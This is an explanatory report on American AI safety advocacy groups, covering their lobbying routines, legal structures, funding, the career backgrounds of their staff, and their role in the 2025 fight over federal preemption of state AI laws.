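# Who works for AI safety advocacy groups: backgrounds, tactics and credibility

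## The groups, and how to classify the people who work for them

An AI safety advocacy group tries to change law or policy to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whereas some other organizations only do research. These harms include AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, as well as AI systems that people can no longer control. Most of the American groups appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most work in Washington, where they ask Congress for measures such as safety audits, disclosure requirements for AI developers and export controls on advanced chips.

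AI safety advocacy groups are small, so a few hires can set a group's character. Their staff have come from congressional offices, the defense establishment, law, student clubs, the Tea Party, the climate movement and effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and has made preventing AI catastrophe one of its main causes. Two common claims are that legislators trust advocates with political experience and that the field draws on too small a network to deserve trust. Testing either claim requires a clear idea of what the groups do and a consistent way to describe who works there.

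### What the work consists of

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote the fullest public account of the daily routine in a 2025 appeal for donations. His staff's main work was holding half-hour meetings with the House and Senate aides responsible for AI policy, most of whom they saw about once a quarter. They explained the catastrophic risks and offered to introduce the aides to technical experts, sympathetic companies and voters from the member's district. He reports that many aides had never heard that AI could endanger the public on that scale.

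Much of the group's other work was meant to get more meetings. The group held panels on subjects that aides already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet aides who did not yet know it. It held happy hours for the same reason. Op-eds and policy papers helped because an aide who has read about a group in the news is more likely to accept its request for a meeting.

Advocates also work on the text of laws. In April 2024, Green-Lowe's group published a model bill, a complete draft that a member of Congress could introduce. A year later it put out a version meant to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditors and less bureaucracy. It also suggested edits to members' own drafts, endorsed about a dozen bills, and sent in fifteen proposals for the defense and spending bills that Congress has to pass every year. Endorsements matter because aides prefer bills that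 can pass and want to know who else supports them. One of the most common questions in his meetings was what some other group thought of the idea. So advocates also spend a good deal of time with record labels, academics and open-source developers, signing one another's open letters and learning what these groups object to.

Green-Lowe, who was seeking funding when he gave the figure, counted 406 congressional meetings in a little under two years. The count measures access to congressional offices. Trust is harder to win, and influence on a bill is harder still. Three offices accepted his group's edits, but none of those bills passed, which he attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress.

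Some groups also spend on elections. Public First, a funding network that backs candidates who favor AI regulation, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These results don't show how many of the ten would have won without its support.

A think tank publishes analysis and usually stops short of asking members of Congress to vote for a particular bill, though it may work alongside a group that does. Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes an organization that develops policy ideas and educates policymakers, while its partner, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigns for specific legislation. Journalists use the terms more loosely. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks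 influencing AI policy in Washington*, counted ARI among the think tanks. A fellowship programme, by contrast, pays for someone to work inside a congressional office or an agency, and the fellow takes direction from that office.

### Legal forms and the lobbying register

The split between ARI and its partner follows US tax law. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, but it does not have to publish their names.

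A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the super PAC's report names only the nonprofit and not the nonprofit's own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the center of the Public First network, for funding super PACs this way, and notes that two industry-friendly AI-policy nonprofits had not done so by then. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats in one reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

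An organization must sign up to a separate lobbying register if its employees lobby Congress or the executive branch beyond modest thresholds of time and money. It must then report every quarter who lobbied, on what issues, and how much it spent. Each lobbyist must also list any senior government or congressional job held in the previous twenty years, known as a "covered position".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses and two lobbyists for the third quarter of 2024. The filing also lists the lobbyists' earlier government jobs, not all of them senior. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff and legislative director to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, and his entry also includes a legislative fellowship on the Senate Finance Committee. Satya Thallam had been a senior counselor at the White House budget office and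 chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee.

The lobbying register is one of the most solid sources on anyone's career because the law requires it, but it covers only people who lobby enough to be listed, and only their government jobs. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former congressman, is not in that report.

### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Matsakis traces it to Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s. Its followers first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, and some later turned to humanity's long-term future and the danger of superintelligent machines. The name became a liability in Washington after prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency magnate and one of the movement's biggest backers, with fraud in 2022.

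Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. By October 2023, Matsakis reports, it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. Yet Eric Gastfriend, ARI's other co-founder, told Matsakis in 2023 that he was paying for the whole project himself. Both statements could be true for different dates, so a description of a group's funding needs to include the date.

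### The main groups

Eleven organizations account for most of the people discussed in AI safety advocacy. Two of them, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, were founded before ChatGPT's release, and only the Center for AI Policy is known to have closed.

- Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4) that Carson and Gastfriend founded in late 2023. Carson and Gastfriend (2024), in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, launched it publicly on March 6 of the following year, and it was still publishing in August 2026.
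- The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* promised to be explicit with policymakers about the risk of human extinction. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the 501(c)(4) sibling of a research nonprofit, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, dates it to July 2023. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents its aims in the language of national security and American leadership, with chip manufacturing and the security of computing hardware high on the list.
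- Encode dates from July 2020, when Sneha Revanur started it as a high school student. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, describes its growth from a youth organization into the hub of a coalition that includes family-first conservatives and Hollywood actors.
- The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is the oldest of the eleven. Its best-known act is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
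- The AI Policy Network is a social welfare nonprofit that lobbies Congress on risks including uncontrolled superintelligence. It hired an outside firm, Skyline Capitol, to do so, and Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* counts $130,000 across four filings, a little over half of what ARI reported for a single quarter.
- ControlAI started in London in 2023 and takes its warnings about superintelligence to legislators in Britain and the United States.
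- PauseAI US is the American counterpart of a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, which started in 2025, draws on organizers from the conservative grassroots.
- Humans First recruits from the same part of the political map.
- Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that Carson formed in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It has three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan, and it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

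Carson's two organizations have opposite policies on corporate money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* rules out donations from for-profit companies. Public First Action accepted $20 million from the AI developer Anthropic in February (Anthropic, 2026), and the company's total had reached $40 million by the time POLITICO published McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* after the midterms. A person's appearance on both staff lists therefore doesn't show how either group is funded.

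### Coding people by their past jobs

Each person's classification codes are based on past jobs recorded in a document, such as a lobbying report, an employer's staff page or a news story. A person gets as many codes as those jobs call for. Beliefs should never be inferred from a job.

The code "Hill veteran" covers former members of Congress and former staff of a member or committee. "National security alumnus" covers people who used to work in defense, intelligence or export control, but not people who have only made arguments about China. "EA-trained" covers people who have led an EA group or taken part in a career programme that EA donors created or mainly fund.

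Some people need more than one code. Carson, for example, left Congress in 2005, later served as undersecretary of the Army, and has been out of government since 2016, according to McHugh. He is both a Hill veteran and a national security alumnus. A single code would leave out either the Pentagon background in ARI's leadership or one of the field's few former members of Congress. A senator might take Carson's call because of his years in the House, his time at the Army, or the election money he now helps to direct. Double coding exposes this ambiguity without resolving it, and his case alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

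Encode's staff page lists more people of this kind. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, has a law degree and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, so he is coded as both a lawyer and a Hill veteran. Brian McGrail clerked for two federal judges, litigated in private practice and advised the deputy secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department administers US export controls on chips, but McGrail's entry lists no export work, so he is not coded as a national security alumnus.

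Job titles also mislead. Claire Larkin was a chief of staff, which on Capitol Hill means the top aide in a member's office, but she held the title at a think tank, the Institute for Progress. Seve Christian worked for California's legislature for seven years, not for Congress. Neither counts as a Hill veteran. But Christian was the lead staffer on Senate Bill 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI developers, and so has more experience of getting an AI safety law passed than most Hill veterans. The code is a poor measure of what people can do because it records only where they worked.

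The ban on inferring beliefs matters most for effective altruism (EA). Daniel Colson, who founded a polling and advocacy group called the AI Policy Institute, once helped run a project that aimed to start an EA student group at every college. By October 2023, Matsakis writes, he was trying to distance himself from the movement. His work on that project is enough to classify him as EA-trained, but a claim about what he believes now would need separate evidence. The same goes for Gastfriend, who co-founded Harvard's EA student group.

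The EA-trained code does not cover people just because their employer takes money from Coefficient Giving. If it did, Calidas would count as EA-trained for having worked at ARI, whatever he did in the Senate, and so would everyone else on ARI's payroll. The field would then look insular no matter whom the groups hired.

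## What staff lists show and what they leave out

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives a short career history for each person on its staff page and has several times the staff of Encode or ControlAI, so it is the best place to try out the codes on a whole organization. A copy of ARI's *Team* from August 2026 lists 36 people. Two counts gave the same totals: eight had served in Congress or on its staff, four had a military or Defense Department background, and three had come from organizations that research AI safety. Carson is in both the congressional and defense groups, so the three groups include 14 people. The other 22 came from universities, law and recruiting firms, nonprofits, companies and other parts of government.

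The congressional figure is reliable because all eight people counted fit the definition of a Hill veteran, from Carson down to a former policy assistant on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party. A ninth person had worked for Florida's House of Representatives, so counting state legislatures would raise the share from 22% to 25%.

The defense figure is much less reliable. One of the four is an analyst who graduated from the Air Force Academy and lists no military post afterwards. The code "national security alumnus" also covers export control, which adds two people. One was a senior adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, and the other worked on export controls at a private law firm. Both count because the code is based on the type of work, not the employer.

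A former State Department foreign affairs officer and a former Treasury adviser on cyber policy do not count. Either job may have involved intelligence work, but their biographies don't mention any, and the coding relies on documents rather than guesses. Internships don't count either. The table below shows how the number grows under looser rules, with a November copy of ARI's *Team* for comparison. Each row includes everyone in the rows above it.

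| Past jobs counted (own count) | August copy | November copy |
|---|---|---|
| Military or Defense Department posts | 3 (8%) | 6 (17%) |
| Plus the academy graduate | 4 (11%) | 7 (19%) |
| Plus export control | 6 (17%) | 9 (25%) |
| Plus State Department and Treasury cyber posts | 8 (22%) | 10 (28%) |
| Plus State Department internships | 10 (28%) | 12 (33%) |

The export control row matches the definition, so six of the 36 people on the August copy are national security alumni. Someone playing down ARI's links to the security establishment could honestly report three, and someone playing them up could report ten. Half the people on the list have some federal experience, if interns, fellows and the academy graduate count.

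Few staff came from AI safety research bodies, however that category is defined. Three had worked at places such as MATS, a research training programme, and Convergence Analysis, a think tank. A fourth would count if the category included contractors who test whether AI companies' models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### How fast a list goes out of date

The August copy was already out of date when it was saved. ARI had the same text online in May. The copy also names Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, as an adviser, although he had died by August. *Meet the Team*, a page from NSI, a security institute at George Mason University, already listed him in memoriam in May.

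The October version of ARI's *Team* lists 38 people. Seven have worked on Capitol Hill, one came from an AI safety research body, and seven have a military or Defense Department background, up from four on the older list. One of the seven with a defense background is a non-resident fellow and arguably not staff. By late November the total was back to 36, and nobody from a safety research body remained.

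A critic could use the August copy to say that one in twelve of ARI's people came from AI safety research, while a defender could use the November copy to say that none did. Of the three people counted in August, only one was a policy analyst, and the others worked on external relations and fundraising. It also matters whether advisers are counted, because ARI's advisory board still includes Stuart Russell, who directs a center at Berkeley that studies how to keep AI compatible with human interests. ARI states that its advisers have no official authority over its decisions.

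### The same codes at other groups

Encode publishes fuller biographies than ARI. Of the ten people on its July 2026 page, only Nathan Calvin has worked on Capitol Hill, and none has worked in national security. Calvin and another lawyer previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is an advocacy group rather than a research body.

In November 2026, CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* named only one person, executive director Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill. A share of 100% is meaningless when the list has one name, especially since the Action Fund has employed other people, including the two Encode lawyers.

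The codes are harder to apply to the Alliance for Secure AI. In March 2026, its *Meet the Team* listed ten people, four of whom had worked in congressional offices or for a committee. Two of the four had held substantial jobs there, one running digital communications for the Speaker of the House and the other serving as counsel to one Democratic senator and press secretary to another. The other two were a communications fellow and a press assistant whose biography doesn't specify their congressional roles. A stricter rule would exclude them and halve the count. The former Senate counsel is also the group's only national security alumnus, because his biography says he later advised on national security at the Department of Homeland Security.

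The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, has no code. He ran Senator John Cornyn's re-election campaign in 2014 and has advised several House members, but a campaign is legally separate from a member's office and its workers are not congressional staff. He also served as an officer in the Texas State Guard, a state force outside the Defense Department. Steinhauser probably knows more members of Congress than most former junior aides do, but the Hill veteran code doesn't cover those connections.

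Some groups publish too little to code their staff's backgrounds. In May 2026, ControlAI's *About Us* listed nine names with job titles but no career histories. The list may also have been incomplete, because ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), a job notice from April, describes a post that reports to the group's United States director, and nobody on the May list had that title. The notice shows that ControlAI mainly wanted to reach Republican members of Congress and the national security community, but not that the person hired came from either group.

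The Future of Life Institute likewise gave names and titles on its July 2026 staff page, though longer biographies exist for some of its leaders. The institute's biography *Michael Kleinman* describes the head of its US policy work as coming from Meta's AI policy team and, before that, Amnesty International. Its biography *Mark Brakel* describes its global policy director as a former Dutch diplomat. Hamza Chaudhry leads its work on AI and national security, but the Federation of American Scientists' biography *Hamza Chaudhry* lists a leadership fellowship and a public policy degree at Harvard and no earlier defense or intelligence job.

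For the AI Policy Network and PauseAI US, the count includes only their leaders. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall*. In July 2025 the group advertised for someone with "deep Capitol Hill experience" to run its lobbying with him (AI Policy Network, *Vice President of Government Affairs*, 2025). Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and once worked at a think tank, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Neither leader's earlier job received a code. PauseAI US still reports 194 meetings with lawmakers, so a leader without Hill experience can get access.

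| Group (own count) | Date of copy | People listed | Hill veterans | National security alumni | From AI safety research bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, older text | August 2026 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| ARI | November 2026 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | March 2026 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Encode | July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CAIS Action Fund | November 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ControlAI | May 2026 | 9 | No biographies | No biographies | No biographies |
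| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Not counted | Titles only | Titles only | Titles only |
| AI Policy Network | Undated | President only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PauseAI US | Undated | Leader only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four groups with usable staff pages list 57 people, using ARI's November list. Thirteen of them, a little under a quarter, are Capitol Hill veterans, and each group has at least one. Ten have national security backgrounds, and nine of those work at ARI. Beall also came from the Pentagon and works at another group, but a general claim that AI safety advocacy recruits from the defense establishment would rest mostly on one employer.

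More than half of the 57 have no code. Public debate about these groups tends to focus on former congressional aides, Pentagon officials and effective altruists, but a typical employee is more likely to have come from a communications job, a university or another nonprofit.

### What a biography leaves out

Groups choose what goes into their staff biographies, and most biographies have space for two or three jobs. The omissions are easiest to see when someone changes employer, as a press officer did when she moved from the Alliance to ARI in 2026. Her Alliance biography included a congresswoman's re-election campaign and the Nevada branch of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation. Her ARI biography leaves out both. There is no reason to suspect concealment, since ARI cuts everyone's career to a line or two, but someone counting staff with campaign or union experience would include her if they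 used the Alliance's page and miss her if they used ARI's.

Small differences in wording matter too. The law firm employee counts as a national security alumnus only because later versions of ARI's page list the job as export control analyst, while the August copy lists it as policy analyst. Another employee appears as a former adviser to a Pentagon innovation office in one version and as its former director in another. ARI's lobbying report included Doug Calidas's fellowship on the Senate Finance Committee, but its staff page leaves it out.

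The most serious omission is past ties to social movements. ARI describes Eric Gastfriend as the former head of a digital health startup and leaves out his effective altruism (EA) student group at Harvard. Staff pages therefore can't be used to count EA-trained people. The table has no column for them because a zero would only mean that nobody had advertised the connection. A job with a senator helps people gain access in Washington, while a past in EA may make access harder, so staff pages probably make these groups look more like ordinary Washington organizations than they are.

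Staff lists leave out outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists three who worked for that group and had previously held congressional posts. Staff lists also omit people who work for the grantmakers that fund much of this advocacy.

A count of past employers also doesn't show how people are connected. Three of the seven people with defense backgrounds on ARI's November list had worked for the same Pentagon office, the National Security Innovation Network. Two of its seven Hill veterans had worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar. These overlaps don't prove that anyone hired a friend, but they mean that seven Hill veterans don't bring seven separate sets of contacts, and that a group can be insular without hiring anyone from effective altruism.

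### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe used staff pages to estimate that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought this was a poor use of people, arguing that research changes policy mainly by giving advocates something better to say, so an extra researcher adds little when there are few advocates to say it.

He sorted people by job title, mainly using organizations' websites and sometimes LinkedIn. He separated researchers, fellows and policy analysts from staff in government relations, communications and engagement. He divided managers' time between the two groups according to what their teams did, and allocated support staff the same way. He left out government employees, technical AI safety researchers, most professors, and organizations devoted to recruiting or fundraising.

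The result was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. Writers who quoted 3.6 in 2026 were using the same count, unrounded, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the imbalance grew. Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio, on his method, was between three and four to one.

Some of his choices about whom to count change the ratio by about that much. He excluded the ten people at his own Center for AI Policy because the group was running out of money, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers, while still leaving out the Center's staff, would raise it to 4.0. He didn't publish his list of names because, he said, some organizations prefer discretion, but he offered to consider individual requests for it. He had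 a stake in the result, since he ran an advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund.

The bigger difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher and who counts as an advocate. By title, ARI's August list has 11 analysts and research staff, and 10 people in government affairs, communications, coalitions and external relations. Another seven direct policy work, two lead the organization and six handle operations and support. Under Green-Lowe's rule for managers, most of those seven would be grouped with the analysts they supervise. ARI, an advocacy group, could then be counted as having as many as 18 researchers and 10 advocates.

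Titles can also change when the work may have stayed the same. One ARI employee was a "legislative analyst" in October and a "senior analyst of government affairs" in November, and under these rules that change alone reclassifies the employee from researcher to advocate. ControlAI has two "policy researchers" in a campaign to prohibit superintelligence. The distinction between researchers and advocates is clearer at the Alliance, where six of the ten staff do press, creative or social media work.

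Much of the job lies between research and advocacy. An analyst who drafts an amendment for a colleague to take to a Senate office is doing part of the lobbying, whatever their job title. Green-Lowe anticipated a version of this objection. He supposed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, and still got a ratio of nearly three to one. A tenth may be too high for an academic institute, but it looks far too low for the analysts at ARI.

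Even so, misclassification on ARI's scale would not erase the gap. The two groups would be equal only if about 73 of his 202.5 researchers were actually advocates, which is roughly four times the number of analysts and policy directors on ARI's August list. Researchers therefore probably outnumbered advocates in 2025, but the exact ratio depends on whether one counts policy analysts as researchers or advocates.

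## Former members of Congress and congressional staff

Former members of Congress and former aides bring an advocacy group knowledge of procedure, personal contacts and a party label. These lose their value at different speeds. An outsider can learn procedure by studying it, but can't gain the contacts or the party label that way.

Knowing congressional procedure mostly means knowing which bill to attach a proposal to, and when. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so few pass on their own. A former committee aide knows which large bills will pass anyway, when their drafters stop taking additions, and which former colleague controls the text. The rules change slowly, so this knowledge stays useful for years.

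As members leave office and aides change jobs, former members of Congress and staff lose the contacts who would take their calls. Their party affiliation stays useful for longer. A Republican office is less likely to suspect the motives of a visitor who once worked for a Republican senator, even one who left office long ago, but the same affiliation may count against the visitor in a Democratic office.

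### What lobbying clients pay for

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, their revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower in the long term. The lobbyists' knowledge of procedure and party affiliation had not changed, so the sudden drop suggests that part of their fees had depended on their contact with the senator.

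One worry about this design is that senators often leave when their careers are already in decline, so their former aides' business might have been declining too. The 2010 draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), responded that the drop was out of line with earlier revenue trends and also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures. A 2011 version by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues adds that lobbyists lost more when the departing senator had held more powerful committee seats, as one would expect if clients were paying for access.

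The 24% reflects the loss of one senator, not of all a lobbyist's contacts. The remaining 76% of the lobbyist's value includes other contacts in Congress, as well as expertise and everything else.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared contacts with expertise more directly. When members of Congress moved to new committees and started working on different issues, lobbyists tended to follow them to the new issues. This suggests the lobbyists were selling contacts, since a lobbyist selling expertise would be expected to stay with the old issue and find a new member to talk to. There was also some evidence for expertise, as some specialists got a hearing even from politicians of the opposite party, but contacts earned the more consistent premium. A 2011 working paper by Bertrand and colleagues had described the premium for having many connections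 as considerably larger. It identified connections through campaign donations, which are a different kind of tie from having worked in a member's office.

In 2018 research, Joshua McCrain found that former congressional staffers who became lobbyists brought in more revenue when they had more ties to aides still working in Congress. This fits AI safety advocacy, where most meetings are with aides.

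These findings come from commercial lobbying, which differs greatly from nonprofit work. In a 2010 summary, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year, which implies that a typical former aide was bringing in nearly $900,000 a year. ARI's lobbying expenses for one quarter were $230,000. Revenue also measures what clients will pay, and clients can misjudge what they are getting. None of the three projects shows that well-connected lobbyists get more bills passed.

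The research suggests that a single-issue group benefits less from contacts than a lobbying firm does. If a senator moves from the commerce committee to the agriculture committee, a firm can find a farming client, but an AI safety group can't switch to farm issues.

### Brad Carson's route to ARI

Carson, a Democrat and ARI's best-known Hill veteran, represented eastern Oklahoma for two terms and gave up the seat to run for the Senate in 2004. He won 41% of the vote and lost to Tom Coburn. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that he then worked for the Cherokee Nation's businesses, the Pentagon and as a university teacher before becoming president of the University of Tulsa. He co-founded ARI while running the university, and kept that job for ARI's first year and a half before leaving in May 2025 to lead the group full time.

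He told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and can't be experts on everything, so they depend on their staff. Aides tend to use language models, and he thinks they understand the good and the harm these systems can do. He calls aides "a very important audience" for his work.

This is sound advice, but someone who never served in Congress could also give it. The volunteers who started the Center for AI Policy had no background in politics, and they too built their routine around aides. Unlike them, Carson has a former congressman's title and is an unusual kind of Democrat, a moderate who won re-election with 74% of the vote in a district that now elects Republicans by similar margins. His contacts are probably less useful. He left the House 21 years before the Roll Call interview, and most of the members and aides he worked with have since left too.

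Carson's political background also shows in how he describes the danger of AI. He talks about harm to children, students' overreliance on chatbots and lost jobs alongside AI systems that escape human control. He argues that these subjects belong together because a society whose institutions have already decayed will find it harder to deal with an AI system that has the wrong goals. ARI can also raise these subjects with congressional offices that aren't interested in the risk of human extinction but hear from worried parents every week.

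### Senior hires and outside lobbyists

ARI's government affairs team has more recent congressional experience than its president. Doug Calidas, who leads the team, came from the offices of Amy Klobuchar and Joe Manchin, two Democratic senators with very different voters. Mitch Kominsky, a vice president, was technology policy counsel to Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, who became the second-ranking Senate Republican in 2025. In August 2026, ARI also listed a former aide to three House Democrats and a former Senate energy committee staff member on the team.

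Most of ARI's Hill veterans come from Democratic offices, although the pairing of Calidas and Kominsky looks bipartisan. ARI had eight Hill veterans in August, and six of their biographies name a member's office, counting Carson's own. Five of those six people come from Democratic offices, and Kominsky is the only one from a Republican office. The other two worked for committees, and their biographies don't say for which party.

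Hired lobbyists corrected some of this imbalance. A 2024 copy of ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists six outside lobbyists and the government jobs they had to disclose. Three had worked for Democratic members and two for Republicans. The sixth, Lisa Kountoupes, had handled legislative affairs at the White House and advised a chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees much of technology policy. ProPublica cautions that listed lobbyists may no longer work for the client.

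The Republicans were well chosen for work on AI policy. David Peluso had been chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2024. Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director to Senator Todd Young, one of the four leaders of the Senate's AI working group.

But some of these ties were short-lived, because Manchin and McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025. Calidas and Patrick Hayes, another of the outside lobbyists, had both worked for Manchin, so ARI lost two links to the same office. Blanes i Vidal and his colleagues studied this kind of departure, but nobody has measured its effect on ARI.

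Outside lobbyists also pose a problem that employees don't, because they have other clients. One participant in an online debate about AI safety funding claimed that several lobbyists from a single firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. He didn't name the firm or allege a conflict of interest, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Comparing the firm's quarterly reports for the two clients would help check it, since each report lists the lobbyists who worked for that client. Matching names wouldn't prove that the lobbyists did much work for both, because firms sometimes register people who do very little for a client.

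If the claim is true, it weakens the idea that AI companies and safety groups have separate, opposing lobbyists. A firm that serves both an AI company and a safety group sells them the same contacts, which gives the safety group access but no advantage over the company.

### The fights over preemption

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It became the main dispute over AI in Congress in 2025 because the states had started to regulate AI companies and Congress had not. AI companies and their investors mostly wanted a single set of light national rules. Safety groups feared that Congress would override the state laws and put little in their place.

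Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried to do so through must-pass bills, which safety groups also use for their own proposals. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This type of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. The procedural knowledge of former members and staff is most clearly useful for spotting this kind of move early and knowing which rule it has to satisfy.

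On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but the final text left preemption out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). Carson campaigned against both the order and the attempts in Congress.

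The 99 votes are poor evidence of any one group's influence. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he saw it had lost. The decisive events came in the days before the vote, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, which she had her own reasons to defend.

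Forty state attorneys general from both parties also signed a letter against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. Sanders and Schneier credit consumers, advocates and industry associations with years of work for state regulation. Child-safety groups and populist conservatives also fought preemption, and many of them had no interest in catastrophic risk.

Coalition letters like these show aides who else supports an idea. A letter from Republican governors is evidence to a Republican senator of support within the party, which ARI's staff can't supply themselves, whatever jobs they used to have. Advocates can help gather signatures and get the letter to the right aide at the right time. That would be a real contribution, but the signatures don't show who organized the letter. Lobbying reports don't help much either, because they list the issues and the chamber of Congress but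 not the members a lobbyist contacted.

The record shows only that ARI belonged to a large coalition that won. Defeating the moratorium doesn't show that the coalition could pass a safety law, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. NDTV Profit makes the same point about the industry's lobbyists, who can use their access to stop or dilute safety legislation.

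### Public First Action

Public First Action, Carson's other organization, uses bipartisan pairing in elections. Chris Stewart, his Republican co-founder, represented Utah in the House until 2023. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson heads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democrats, and Stewart heads Defending Our Values, the one for Republicans. The founders aimed to raise $50 million to counter what they called "anti-safeguard super PACs", and had passed that goal by the end of June 2026.

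The largest of those rivals is Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It also has one arm for each party (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups on both sides thus respond to a divided Congress by splitting their money this way. A Republican candidate then doesn't have to explain help from a committee that also helps elect Democrats.

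Public First Action's aims reflect concerns from both parties. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the group wants more openness from AI companies and export controls on chips, and it opposes preempting state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. Stewart speaks of children, workers and keeping technology away from China. Republican donors and candidates may take this message more seriously from him than from an adviser without his background, because he has won Republican primaries.

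One of Stewart's recent contacts is Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, his former legal counsel, who succeeded him in the House. Defending Our Values spent almost $1 million supporting her, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Maloy has also introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so the network could have backed her for that alone.

### Who paid

The best-known donor, Anthropic, followed its February gift with a second $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) states that the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence any election. The restriction has limited effect because Anthropic's money for education frees the group to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

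Those other donors are mostly anonymous. In April 2026, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from donors the public couldn't identify had reached the super PACs through the nonprofit. The same method gives a much larger figure for the period to the end of September. By then, Public First Action had passed about $15.4 million to the Democratic arm, $7.9 million to the Republican arm and $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, also called Public First. These transfers totaled about $24 million, or roughly four-fifths of everything the three had raised, excluding transfers among them.

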